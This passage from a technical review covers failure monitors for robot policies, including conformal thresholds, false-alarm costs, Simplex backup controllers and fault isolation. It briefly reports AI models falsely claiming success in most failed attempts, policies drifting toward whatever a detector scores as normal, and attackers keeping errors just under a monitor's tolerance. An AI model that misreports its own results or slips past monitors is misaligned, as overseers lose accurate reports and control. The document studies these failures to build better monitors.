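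The data came from 170 trials of a physical robot, 70 of them with all four legs intact. The detector flagged 99.89% of samples when the left front leg was missing and 96.86% when the right front leg was. It also flagged about 16% and 18% of the healthy samples, respectively, which is roughly ten false flags a second at the robot's rate of 60 samples a second.

Counting flags over several samples could remove most of the false alarms. In half a second, a healthy leg would produce about five flags in 30 samples and a missing leg 29 or 30, though the false alarms might come in bursts. The team tested the detector on recorded data rather than a running robot and reported no warning time. The robot's hopping gait came from a hand-designed controller, and a missing leg is a far more obvious fault than a weak motor. A faulty joint sensor would probably also trigger the detector, which cannot distinguish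 it from a damaged leg.

### Setting the threshold from healthy runs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that limits the false-alarm rate, which a threshold chosen by trial does not. Engineers record n healthy runs and note the highest score in each. If a new healthy run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 runs. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, engineers sort the n scores from low to high and set the threshold to the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

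*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and an α of 0.05. With the scores ranked from lowest to highest, the threshold is the one at position 20 × 0.95 = 19, which is the largest. A new healthy run exceeds the threshold only if its score is the highest of all 20, which has a probability of 5%.

This limit covers the whole run, so the probability of even one false alarm during a new successful run is at most the chosen level (*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, 2026). It holds for any way of computing the scores, even a useless one, because it doesn't require the monitor to catch a minimum share of failures.

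The false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of healthy runs the engineers might have recorded. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that none of the 19 runs falls among the most unusual tenth of healthy runs, in which case the threshold would give false alarms in more than 10% of healthy runs.

Scores often rise as a run goes on, so many detectors let the threshold vary with time. They take the average healthy score at each moment and add a margin wide enough that most healthy runs stay below the threshold from start to finish. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets its threshold this way but omits the correction for a limited number of runs, so it treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

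The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that calibration runs and later runs could be swapped without changing the statistics. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists what breaks this condition in practice: successive measurements are correlated, hardware wears, sensors drift, and surroundings and operators change. Using one score per run addresses correlation within a run but not the other problems.

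Changing the policy also breaks the condition. Wan and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for a frozen policy but weakens for one trained against the detector, because training shifts its behaviour towards whatever the detector scores as normal. A fleet that keeps learning after deployment would need new healthy runs after each update. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but their guarantee holds only in the long run.

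### What a monitor can read

Besides checking residuals, a monitor can compare several dynamics models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the data were plentiful and differ where data were scarce, so their disagreement signals unfamiliar conditions. It does not show whether the outcome depends on chance. On the thin ice from the planning example, models that minimise squared error would all predict the same average between crossing and falling, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the outcome was predictable.

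A monitor can check the robot against written rules, which need no training data. In signal temporal logic, a formal language for such rules, each rule gives a margin that is positive when the robot obeys it. Wan and colleagues use the rule that a gripper must close within 0.25 m of the table. Closing at 0.10 m leaves a margin of 0.15 m, and closing at 0.30 m gives −0.05 m. The monitor can also apply the rule to predicted states, which gives several steps of warning, and use conformal prediction to allow for prediction errors. But inaccurate measurements make the margin inaccurate. SafeManip, a set of safety rules, uses exact positions from a simulator, and a physical robot would have to estimate them from its sensors.

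The table follows from how each kind of monitor works.

| Monitor reads | Sensor error | Motor error | Look-ahead error | Reward error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residuals | Drift and sudden faults, but not a steady bias | Yes | No | No |
| Disagreement among models | If the readings become unfamiliar | If the motion becomes unfamiliar | Where data were scarce | No |
| The policy's internal features | If they resemble earlier failures | Once the effects reach the observation | If similar failures were in the training data | If the training labels counted the exploit as a failure |
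| Camera images | Not if the same camera is at fault | Once the effects are visible | Often only after the harm | If the monitor judges success correctly |
| Written rules | Not if the rule uses the faulty sensor | Once the movement breaks a rule | If applied to predicted states | If a rule forbids the exploit |

### *SAFE* and its successors

Most of the recent failure detectors for robot arms monitor vision-language-action models, which usually learn by imitation. *SAFE* (2025) feeds the activations from the last internal layer of such a model into a small network, which computes a failure score at every step. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a time-varying conformal threshold. The network is trained on successful and failed runs of many tasks so that it can also detect failures in tasks it wasn't trained on. It adds less than a millisecond of computing time per step.

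On a physical Franka arm with 13 tasks, a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success 87% of the time on tasks used in training and 64% of the time on new tasks. Guessing would give 50%. The false alarm rate on new tasks exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks because the calibration runs came from other tasks.

In simulation, *SAFE* often raised its alarm before a person watching the video would have stepped in. With one policy, it predicted 40% of the failures after just one step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these early alarms probably reflect a difficult task or starting position rather than an error in progress.

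*SAFE* gives every step in a run the same training label, so if a robot grasps a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, even the good grasp is labelled as failing. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, require only that the detector's highest score in a failed run exceed its highest score in a successful one. They also find the sharpest rise in each failed run and train the scores after it to be higher on average than those before it. Their detector was trained without hand-marked failure times, but its alarms came near the hand-marked start of the failure. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was up to 11.7 percentage points above that of the best earlier detector of this type. The tests included a physical xArm 6. *FailureSpot* (2026) provides hand-marked times for when each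 failure begins and when the robot recovers, so that engineers can grade a detector moment by moment.

Changed surroundings are a harder test for a monitor. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration runs. On a physical arm running the policy π0-FAST, this raised the detector's F1 from 0.75 to 0.81. With another policy, π0, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Because more than half of the test runs failed, a program that always predicts failure would have scored 0.77 for π0-FAST and 0.73 for π0, which is better than the π0 detector did with or without the added variations.

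Other designs do not use the internal layers. *ActProbe* (2026) reads only the commands, partly because internal features mix the look of the scene with the robot's behaviour and partly because makers of closed models do not give access to them. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals that take little compute. One works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations, and the other when it keeps repeating a failed action.

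### A clock as a failure detector

A detector can score well just by measuring how long the robot has been running. Many tests stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit. An alarm that goes off late enough therefore flags nearly every failure and almost no successes, even if it uses no sensor data. *SAFE* guards against this in such tests by cutting every run of a task to the length of the shortest one.

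FIPER, a 2025 detector, combines a measure of how unfamiliar the observations are with uncertainty about the next commands. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied the same calibration to a detector that uses only elapsed time. They also measured FIPER's balanced accuracy on only those runs still going after a quarter of the maximum time, where the elapsed-time detector is no better than guessing.

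| Task | Clock | FIPER | FIPER, runs still going at a quarter of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Stacking | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| PushT | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Pretzel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| PushChair | 1.00 | 0.97 | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. To confirm the cause, the team ran 816 new simulated episodes and changed only the rule for ending an episode. The clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.97.

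A clock's alarms come late, so it should score worse on a measure that gives less credit for late detection. On such a measure, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks. Detection time alone can't replace this measure because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes, a detector that instantly raises an alarm on every run has an excellent detection time.

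Li and colleagues also measured how much camera images help a monitor that already has the time, the robot's state and its commands. In 1,248 simulated episodes, images raised the monitor's probability of ranking a failure above a success by only 0.0035, well below the 0.02 that the team had set in advance as a useful improvement. They conclude that nobody has yet shown that these methods can give a useful early warning from images.

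### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose one run in 1,000 is faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy runs. In 100,000 runs, 100 are faulty and the monitor catches 90 of them. The other 99,900 runs produce 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, come from faulty runs.

If 14% of runs failed, as in many test sets, about 94% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A monitor can therefore look reliable on a benchmark but give mostly false alarms on a robot that seldom fails. If one run in 1,000 had a fault, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct. Conformal prediction needs about 1,100 healthy runs to guarantee a rate that low.

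How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what they cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this in simulation with a robot that stops and starts again after every alarm. In one setting, 13.7% of runs failed, always by running out of time. The team counted one restart as a cost of 1 and the time spent on a failed run as about 0.23. An ideal detector that stopped every failed run at once would save this 0.23. A false alarm costs the restart plus a new attempt, about 1.3 in all. The highest false-alarm rate that still pays is therefore about

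(0.137 × 0.23) / (0.863 × 1.3) ≈ 2.8%

Some real monitors raised far more false alarms. The team set one built like *SAFE* to a false-alarm rate of 5%, but its rate on new tasks was 26.5%. Another, which measures how much a policy's sampled commands differ, had a rate of 2.3%, within the limit for its policy. It was still estimated to cost slightly more than never stopping a run, because the limit assumes a detector that catches every failure immediately. With the two stronger policies, no monitor clearly cost less than letting every run continue. A monitor like *SAFE* saved money in three of six tests with weaker policies, which failed more often.

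This calculation leaves out damage. If every failure also caused damage equivalent to five restarts, and an immediate alarm prevented that damage, the same formula would give an acceptable false-alarm rate of about 40%. A robot that handles glass therefore needs a much more sensitive monitor than one that stacks foam blocks.

### Are cheap, early verdicts less trustworthy?

Wan and colleagues' survey groups verdicts on robot behaviour by who or what supplies them. Verdicts that are easier to obtain are generally less closely tied to the task. Human judgement is the closest to the task but the hardest to obtain. Rules are easy to apply and can even come with formal proofs, as long as their assumptions hold. Trained models can score every moment of a run but may fail on unfamiliar data. A score taken from the policy itself requires almost no extra effort, but it mainly measures how familiar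 the behaviour is to the policy, so a familiar-looking failure can pass as normal.

Some of the evidence fits. The drop in FIPER's accuracy among runs still going at a quarter of the time suggests that early verdicts are worse, and *SAFE* lost much of its accuracy on new tasks. But greater accuracy does not always require more computation. Park and colleagues' detector was 13.1 percentage points more accurate than a large vision-language model that watched the robot, and it ran over 2,000 times as fast. A distance sensor with a stopping rule also needs little computation and responds early, and it is quite trustworthy on the narrow question of whether something is in the way.

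The argument that early signals are less trustworthy seems stronger than the argument that signals needing little computation are. Before a robot drops a cup, some of the evidence that it will do so may not exist yet, and more computation can't supply it. The trustworthiness of a signal that needs little computation depends on how well it suits the error. The survey also compares the groups by argument and example and does not score them all on the same runs, so it supports only a general tendency.

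### When the monitor shares the policy's mistake

Adding a second monitor can greatly reduce false alarms. If two monitors with the rates above made independent errors, and the robot reacted only when both raised an alarm, 89% of its reactions would be to real faults, up from 8%. It would still catch 81% of the faults. But if both monitors use the same camera, dirt on the lens can cause errors in both at once, and the second monitor adds little.

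A monitor that relies on the same sensor as the policy will miss whatever that sensor fails to detect. For example, if a laser scanner's beam passes through a glass door, no program that reads only that scanner can warn the robot about the door.

A shared reward model causes the same problem for reward errors. On the drawer task, a monitor that applied Robometer's recommended threshold to finished attempts would accept most of those on the wrong drawer and reject about a quarter of those on the right one. A small sensor on each drawer would be a better monitor because it would not share the reward model's error.

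*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled rover whose monitor is only partly separate from its policy, which was trained by reinforcement learning. The monitor runs in an isolated part of the rover's computer, so a crash or intrusion on the policy's side does not reach it. It does not use the camera, but it relies on the same laser scanner distances that the policy steers by. If the scanner reported an obstacle as too far away, the monitor and the policy could fail together. The team leaves sensor faults to a separate detector, which it did not build.

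### What the robot can do after an alarm

The monitor restricts the rover more as an obstacle gets closer. When an obstacle enters the outermost of three zones, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and in the next zone to 1 m/s. In the innermost zone the rover stops, and a person has to confirm before the policy can drive again. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered the stop within 100 ms, the time between two laser scans. At 1 m/s, the rover travels up to 10 cm during this delay, so the zones have to allow for both the delay and the braking distance.

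Graded responses also make false alarms less disruptive. A robot that slows down needlessly loses a few seconds, but a person has to attend to it if it stops. Engineers can therefore set a sensitive threshold for slowing down and a stricter one for stopping.

Stopping is not safe for every robot. A balancing robot falls over if it cuts its motors. For these robots, the Simplex architecture keeps a simple, well-understood controller ready to take over from the learned one, much like a shield's backup policy. Nesti and colleagues demonstrated this on a physical inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright. They calculated a region from which the simple controller can always recover, and an index that reaches 1 at the region's edge. The simple controller takes over when the index reaches 1, and the learned controller returns only when it has dropped below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching.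 The simple controller also takes over if the learned controller's commands arrive late.

A robot can also try to recover by itself. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state throughout 66 failed runs and restarted from each saved point. When the policy carried on as before, it had at least an even chance of success from some saved point in only 14 runs. That rose to 34 runs when the robot could instead pause, put down what it was holding, pull its arm back and try again. But with weaker policies, this reduced the chances of recovery.

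What any response can achieve depends on how early it starts. In those 66 runs, the last step from which the manoeuvre was likely to succeed was about step 64 of 220 (the median of the runs that had such a step). A monitor that checked whether the arm had stopped making progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

The response also has to work despite the fault. A robot with a blinded camera can slow down and feel its way with its joints, but it should not use that camera to drive back to its charging station. If a leg motor is weak, a backup controller that assumes full strength may cause the fall it is meant to prevent. When the monitor cannot tell which part has failed, the safest response relies on as few parts as possible, such as lowering the body to the ground and calling a person.

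## How can one tell which error caused a failure?

An alarm shows that something is wrong with a robot, but it often does not show which part is at fault. The operator has to decide whether to replace a motor, recalibrate a sensor or retrain the policy, and the wrong choice can make the robot perform worse.

### Two faults with the same residual

The leg joint in the earlier example carries a 30 N·m load and, when healthy, settles 0.10 rad short of its target. Suppose the motor's electronics control the joint using an angle sensor inside the motor, while the policy and the monitor read a separate sensor on the joint. The monitor predicts a reading 0.10 rad short of the target, but the joint sensor reads 0.20 rad short.

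A motor at half strength would cause this residual, because the leg would sag by another 0.10 rad. A joint sensor that reads 0.10 rad too low would cause the same residual even though the leg is in the right position. Raising the target angle by 0.10 rad would correct the sag from the weak motor, but it would lift the leg too far if the sensor were at fault.

*Algebraic Fault Detection and Identification for Rigid Robots* (2019) formally distinguishes detecting a fault from isolating it, which means finding the faulty part. Engineers need a residual that responds to a fault in order to detect it, and isolating it also requires that different faults produce different residuals.

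Some residuals distinguish only certain faults. *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification for Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025) divides what a spacecraft achieved by what a model predicted. In its worked example, an actuator that moves the craft 0.15 units instead of 0.10 gives a ratio above 1, and a sensor that has lost 30% of its sensitivity gives 0.7. By the paper's formula, however, an actuator that moves the craft too little also gives a ratio below 1, so a low ratio could come from either a sensor or an actuator fault.

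### A second sensor

Readings from the motor's own sensor can show which of the two explanations for the sagging leg is right. So can a test in which the robot lifts its foot to remove the load (ignoring the leg's own weight).

| Measurement | Motor at half strength | Joint sensor reads 0.10 rad too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint sensor, 30 N·m load | 0.20 rad short | 0.20 rad short |
| Motor's own sensor, 30 N·m load | 0.20 rad short | 0.10 rad short |
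| Joint sensor, no load | On target | 0.10 rad short |

When two sensors disagree, however, either could be wrong. If the motor's own sensor reads 0.10 rad too high, all three measurements match the right-hand column, but the leg really is 0.10 rad too low. Telling the two cases apart requires another measurement, for example from a camera that can see the leg.

The measurements also have to stay separate. Many robots combine their sensor readings into a single estimate of the state, which spreads one sensor's error to the others. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) describes this problem for an arm with joint sensors and a camera. Its method therefore computes two extra estimates, one without the camera and one without the joint sensors, and uses them only to find the faulty sensor.

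In *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023), a fault in one sensor could likewise push a healthy sensor's residual over its threshold. The method instead uses how fast each residual changes, because a sudden fault produces a spike in the faulty sensor's own residual, though a slow drift would barely produce one. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) uses several residuals, each designed to be unaffected by faults in one sensor or actuator. If every residual changes except the one unaffected by the left knee motor, that motor is probably at fault.

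### A test movement

A good test movement is one for which the competing explanations predict different results. Utimula, Hayaschi and colleagues (2022), in *Using reinforcement learning to autonomously identify the source of errors*, turned this into a search problem. Three simulated robots move on a flat surface under the control of a base station. One of them no longer appears to move in the y-direction, either because its actuator has failed or because its position sensor no longer registers that movement. The base looks for the sequence of commands g that maximises

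D(g) = ‖ predicted state if the actuator failed − predicted state if the sensor failed ‖

Nearly all commands give a difference of zero, so methods that improve a plan by small steps can't tell which changes help. The team used reinforcement learning for the search, and the robots learned to bump into the suspect robot. If its actuator has failed but its sensor works, the base registers the bump. If the sensor has failed, the base registers nothing. Over 50 separate training runs, 94% of the plans learned with a simple network separated the two explanations, compared with 78% of those learned with a network that had a memory.

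The team worked only in simulation, and testing by collision could damage a physical robot. On hardware, the test movement would also have to be safe under every explanation not yet ruled out. For example, lifting one foot is a poor test if another leg may be too weak to carry the extra weight.

### Replacing one component in a replay

Engineers with a simulator can repeat the failed run with one component replaced by a perfect one. They have to simulate the rest of the run afresh, because the recorded readings no longer match what the robot would sense once it moves differently.

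Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, tested the same control programs with measured and exact object positions. The programs succeeded in 63% of simulated episodes when they measured the positions from camera images and in 83% when the simulator supplied the exact positions. Measurement errors therefore account for about 20 percentage points of the failures, and the other 17 points need a different explanation. The programs were written by an AI model, not learned through reinforcement learning, but the comparison would work equally well for a learned policy.

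For the cart at the staircase, a few measurements are enough to tell the four errors apart:

| Error | Reading when the brake command comes | Reading at a measured 0.30 m | Stopping distance on open floor | Replacement that prevents the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor reads 0.10 m too far | 0.30 m | 0.40 m | 0.25 m | True distance |
| Brakes give 60% of the force | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.42 m | Full braking force |
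| Controller predicts only 0.2 s ahead | 0.20 m | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | Prediction 0.3 s ahead |
| Beam past the edge counts as a delivery | No brake command | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | Correct reward, then retraining |

One can distinguish the last two errors from the others using the recorded commands alone. One can then identify the faulty sensor by checking its readings with a tape measure, and the weak brakes by testing them from 1 m/s, well away from the stairs. Replacing the reward in a replay would change nothing, because the frozen policy does not use it.

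A replay may also show that fixing either of two faults would have prevented the failure. In the earlier example of two small faults, the sensor read 0.04 m too far and the brakes worked at 90% of their force. The cart would have stopped 2 cm before the edge with only the sensor fixed, or 1 cm before it with only the brakes fixed, so the fall can't be attributed to just one fault.

### Comparing the reward with the task

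Engineers test for reward corruption by comparing the observed reward with a measure of the task that does not depend on the same sensor or program. For the cart, they could ask customers which parcels arrived. If the beam has counted 100 deliveries and customers confirm three, the reward is corrupt. If both counts are low, the reward has recorded the failure correctly, and something else probably caused it, or the reward came too rarely for the robot to learn from it.

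The comparison should cover the whole run. In the example with a delayed penalty, the cart earned 1 point at the beam and lost 5 points two seconds later. The total of −4 fits a run that went badly, which suggests that the discount factor caused the failure, even though the cart should not have earned a point at the beam.

The independent measure can itself be wrong. In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) had AI models write and revise control programs for a physical two-armed robot. During a game of tic-tac-toe, the checking program's detector merged two touching rings into one, so the program reported that the robot had failed to place a ring. After the detector was corrected, the same image passed the same test, though the robot had not moved. In a block-stacking task, successful runs had large reported position errors because the program was using the wrong camera view. The reported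 errors shrank once it used the right view, but this does not show that the robot moved more accurately.

A policy trained on the tic-tac-toe detector's verdicts would have lost reward for correct moves. Someone had to look at the image to discover this, because it could not have been found in the robot's own records.

### Finding a faulty sensor from outside the policy

The tests so far check one possible cause at a time, but a walking robot has dozens of sensors. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the faulty sensor using only the policy's inputs and outputs. They tested URMA, a frozen walking policy trained by reinforcement learning, on a simulated Unitree Go2. A gyroscope error alone could make the policy fail. When the gyroscope overstated the robot's rate of turn by 0.3 rad/s, the robot failed to walk properly in all 16 trials.

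The team built a readable copy of the policy, a simple formula that predicts the 12 joint targets the policy will output:

joint target = regular gait + correction

The regular gait depends only on the commanded speed and the phase, which is how far the robot is through its step cycle. The correction is a baseline plus a contribution from each of 57 inputs. Each contribution is the input's value multiplied by a weight that changes with speed and phase. Because the contributions add up, one can see how much each sensor changed the command. The copy never controls the robot during diagnosis.

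To assign blame, the method divides the step cycle into 20 parts and records the average correction and the average contributions of a healthy robot in each part. When a correction differs from its average by more than two standard deviations, the method computes for every sensor

blame = (contribution − healthy contribution) × direction of the abnormal correction

where the direction is +1 if the correction is too high and −1 if it is too low. It then adds up the blame over time and over all joints. Suppose a correction is 0.08 too high. If the thigh sensor's contribution has risen by 0.06, the gyroscope's has risen by 0.03 and a foot sensor's has fallen by 0.01, their scores are 0.06, 0.03 and −0.01, and the method suspects the thigh sensor.

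The method then corrects the suspect sensor's reading before the policy receives it. For a reading that normally rises and falls with each step, it substitutes the healthy average for that phase of the step. For steadier readings, it estimates the bias and subtracts it. With an offset of 0.3 on one thigh sensor, this correction raised the number of successful trials from 3 of 16 to all 16.

The team injected 37 sensor faults, including offsets, drift, stuck readings and dropouts. Using 16 recorded runs per fault, the method ranked the right sensor first for 27 of them. The repair tests covered 20 of the faults in 640 new runs, half of which included a push in a random horizontal direction. A run counted as walking if the robot lasted 20 seconds and roughly kept its commanded speed and direction.

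| Method of choosing the sensor to repair | Faults identified, of 37 | Runs with walking, of 640 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Most unusual reading | 8 | 248 |
| Copy made of decision trees | 5 | 277 |
| Readable copy | 27 | 429 |
| Readable copy, which must also detect the fault | – | 382 |
| Calculation with access to the policy's network | 33 | 408 |
| True faulty sensor | 37 | 451 |

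The most unusual sensor reading does not reliably identify the cause of a failure, because a single fault disturbs the robot's whole gait and many healthy sensors soon give unusual readings too.

A copy's accuracy on a healthy robot is weak evidence that it can diagnose a damaged one. On healthy runs, the copy made of decision trees predicted the policy's commands as well as the readable copy did (both explained about 97.7% of the variation), but it identified only five faults. One possible reason is that healthy readings tend to move together. If two sensors always agree, a copy can use either one and predict equally well, but it may attribute the fault to the wrong one when they diverge.

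The 429 successful runs relied on advance knowledge that a fault was present and on a diagnosis already made from earlier recordings. When the method had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault within a single run, the robot walked in 382 runs. The method raised an alarm in 454 of the 640 faulty runs, nearly always at the earliest moment the rules allowed, about 5.5 seconds after the start. It raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

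The choice of faults inflates the overall result. The team picked ten of the faults partly because an early version of the method did well on them. On the nine of these used in the repair tests, the share of runs in which the robot walked rose from 32% to 76%. On the other eleven, it rose from 47% to 60%, which is probably a better guide to how well the method would work on new faults.

The ranking of methods also changed from robot to robot. With new copies fitted to two other simulated robots, the method identified 6 of 13 faults on the Unitree Go1 and 8 of 13 on ANYmal C. Repair still increased the number of runs in which the robot walked, from 197 to 305 of 352 on the Go1 and from 162 to 265 on ANYmal C. The calculation with access to the policy's network had led to fewer successful runs than the method on the Go2, but it led to more on these two robots, with 319 on the Go1 and 283 on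 ANYmal C.

Ziegler and colleagues tested only one policy and did not use a physical robot. Their method can also attribute a failure only to a sensor. If a weak knee motor made the joint lag, the method could identify the knee's angle sensor as faulty and replace its correct reading with one that looks normal, which would remove evidence of the motor fault from the policy's input. The method would need to be combined with a test that distinguishes sensor errors from motor errors.

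### What changes when the robot is told the cause?

General-purpose AI models can now control robots by sending commands or writing code. Their failure rates are weak evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning on the robot, because they were not trained that way. But they can retry a task and explain their choices, so researchers can measure how much a correct diagnosis helps.

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 40 tasks for a simulated arm, each with a hidden cause that makes the obvious approach fail. In one, a card on a shelf has a weight in one end and tips off if the arm slides that end out first. After failing this way, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 slid out the weighted end again in 10 of 11 retries. In another task, one of four identical-looking boxes is an empty carton that collapses under the others. In 15 of 17 cases, the attempt after a collapse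 ended in another collapse. The models usually changed their speed or aim slightly and kept the choice that had caused the failure.

In new sessions where the model was told the cause, it succeeded in all nine runs with the card and all four with the carton. In two other tasks, it succeeded in three of four runs and six of six. The samples are small, but the arm could evidently make the right movement once the model had this information.

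A larger comparison restarted each model from its own failed first attempts and varied only what it was told:

| Information about the failed attempt | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Also the size of the error | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a working solution | 83% | 86% | 58% |

This experiment also replaced one component, the model's diagnosis, with a correct one. Misdiagnosis caused most of Opus 5.5's failures. Sonnet 5.5 still failed in 39% of runs when it knew the cause, partly because it was worse than Opus 5.5 at handling objects.

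When Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra missed the cause, they attributed the failure to a clumsy movement in 51% of attempts and treated the anomaly as a normal part of the scene in 33%. In two tasks with barely visible problems, the models falsely reported success in 85% of failed attempts. In one, Opus 5.5 detected that the gripper had stopped early, concluded that it had reached the bottom of a box, and released a cube on top of a transparent lid. A check based on the model's own report would have counted this as a success.

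The team then told another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, to make small, reversible test movements, recheck finished steps, and change at least one decisive choice after each failure. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%.

More detailed records of each run also help. In simulated tests in *PyRUA-REAL*, an AI model revised its control programs five times. The final programs succeeded in 15% of trials when the model received little more than the outcome of each run, and in 54% when it also received video and joint movements. Each task and condition had only one development session, so chance may account for some of the difference.

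### What 413 failures had in common

In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave the programming agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, direct access to the control software of simulated robots. They then read the records of 413 failed episodes from three benchmarks and assigned one cause to each.

| Cause | Episodes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success test required something the instruction did not mention | 79 | 19% |
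| Success test contradicted the instruction | 19 | 5% |
| Ran out of time or steps while coping with undocumented behaviour of the machine | 140 | 34% |
| Object or force beyond the robot's limits | 75 | 18% |
| Agent's own error in control (46), perception (27) or waiting (27) | 100 | 24% |

In 14 episodes, the agent pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 mm, but the success test required more than 140 mm. In nine others, the instruction was to move the left pot, but the test checked the right one. A policy trained with the pot test as its reward would learn to move the wrong pot. The drawer test is less clearly wrong, because people could reasonably disagree about when a drawer is open.

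The totals depend heavily on the mix of benchmarks. Problems with the success test account for 57% of the failures on LIBERO-PRO but 13% on RoboCasa365, which supplied 302 of the 413 episodes. The totals also depend on the readers' judgement, because the largest group contains episodes in which they found no other decisive error. An episode whose decisive error they overlooked would be counted there too.

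### Rules for assigning blame

Most failed runs contain several errors, so anyone counting the causes of failure needs a rule for choosing which error to count. Suppose a robot has to put a cup and a spoon on a table. It misjudges the cup's position and misses, then picks the cup up on the second try. It parks too far from the table, drops the cup short of the edge, and cannot reach far enough to put down the spoon.

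| Rule | Recorded cause |
| --- | --- |
| First error | Perception |
| First error that the robot never repaired | Parking position |
| First unrepaired error for each unmet requirement | Parking position, counted twice |
| Last error | Reaching |

The second rule is common. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) uses it to classify failures in 150 trials of each of several systems. One of them, the vision-language-action model π0.5, failed 125 times, and the paper attributes 86 of these failures to choosing the wrong object, 38 to planning and only one to grasping. π0.5 may still be bad at grasping, because a failure in which the robot reached for the wrong object was classified as that error regardless of its grip. Fixing the earlier errors could reveal many grasping errors that the count had hidden.

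*RoboQuest* (2026) traces each unmet requirement separately, so one mistake can count several times. Its counts also depend on how it defines each type of error. If a robot fails to open a drawer far enough to see inside, the paper records an execution failure, although one could equally say that the robot lacked information. *GG-Nav* (2026) replaces human judgement with a program that tests for five causes of navigation failure in a fixed order and records the first that applies. This makes the labels repeatable, but a different order could produce different counts. Hu and colleagues take the first error that the robot never repaired and classify it by the smallest change that would have prevented it. They acknowledge that their labels depend on judgement.

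Agreement between reviewers shows that a rule is clear, but not that it finds the right cause. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its labels in both respects. It studied a simulated mobile robot that failed in 81 of 100 episodes, and attributed each failure to the earliest unrepaired error that prevented success. An error counted as repaired if the robot completed the affected step within its next three attempts or later in the run. Under this rule, 21% of failures came from planning, 26% from navigation and parking, and 53% from handling objects. Three reviewers agreed on the broad category in 26 of 30 sampled failures and, in a separate sample, on the detailed cause in 24 of 30.

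The team then added a remedy for each category and left the underlying policy, a vision-language-action model, unchanged. Success rose from 19% to 47% in simulation, and from 5 to 13 of 20 trials on a physical two-armed robot. The diagnosis had therefore identified weaknesses worth fixing. The labels for individual runs may still be wrong, because a better parking position can also make a run succeed when its earlier failure was attributed to a poor grasp.

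## Can someone cause these errors on purpose?

Most of the errors described so far arise by chance. A robot that survives thousands of random faults in testing will probably survive most of those it meets at work, but it may still fail when an attacker chooses the error. The attacker needs only one error that works, and can search for it in advance, wait until the robot is vulnerable, and keep the error small enough that a monitor misses it.

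### Why random tests miss a chosen error

Suppose a walking robot falls only after a specific sequence of ten pushes, one per step, each from one of four directions. Random pushes would topple it about once in a million runs (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576), but an attacker who knows the sequence could topple it every time.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, found a similar contrast in simulation. They pushed an ANYmal robot running a simple walking policy in four standard ways, including constant pushes and short impacts, and saw no falls in 1,000 trials. They then trained an opponent network with reinforcement learning to choose the pushes. With the same maximum force, it toppled the robot every time. Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics made the robot fall in the five minutes they each had, even though they could also change its speed commands.

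According to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a four-legged robot is less stable at certain moments of its stride, so a disturbance at those moments needs little force to unbalance it.

An attacker who knows a monitor's tolerance can also deliberately keep an error below it, which a chance fault would do only by luck. The cumulative-sum monitor in the knee example had an allowance of 1.5°, so a steady lag of 1.4° would never raise an alarm.

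### What the attacker has to control

| Attacker controls | Example | Result | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scene | A printed pattern in the camera's view | Sensor error, although the camera works properly | The robot's surroundings |
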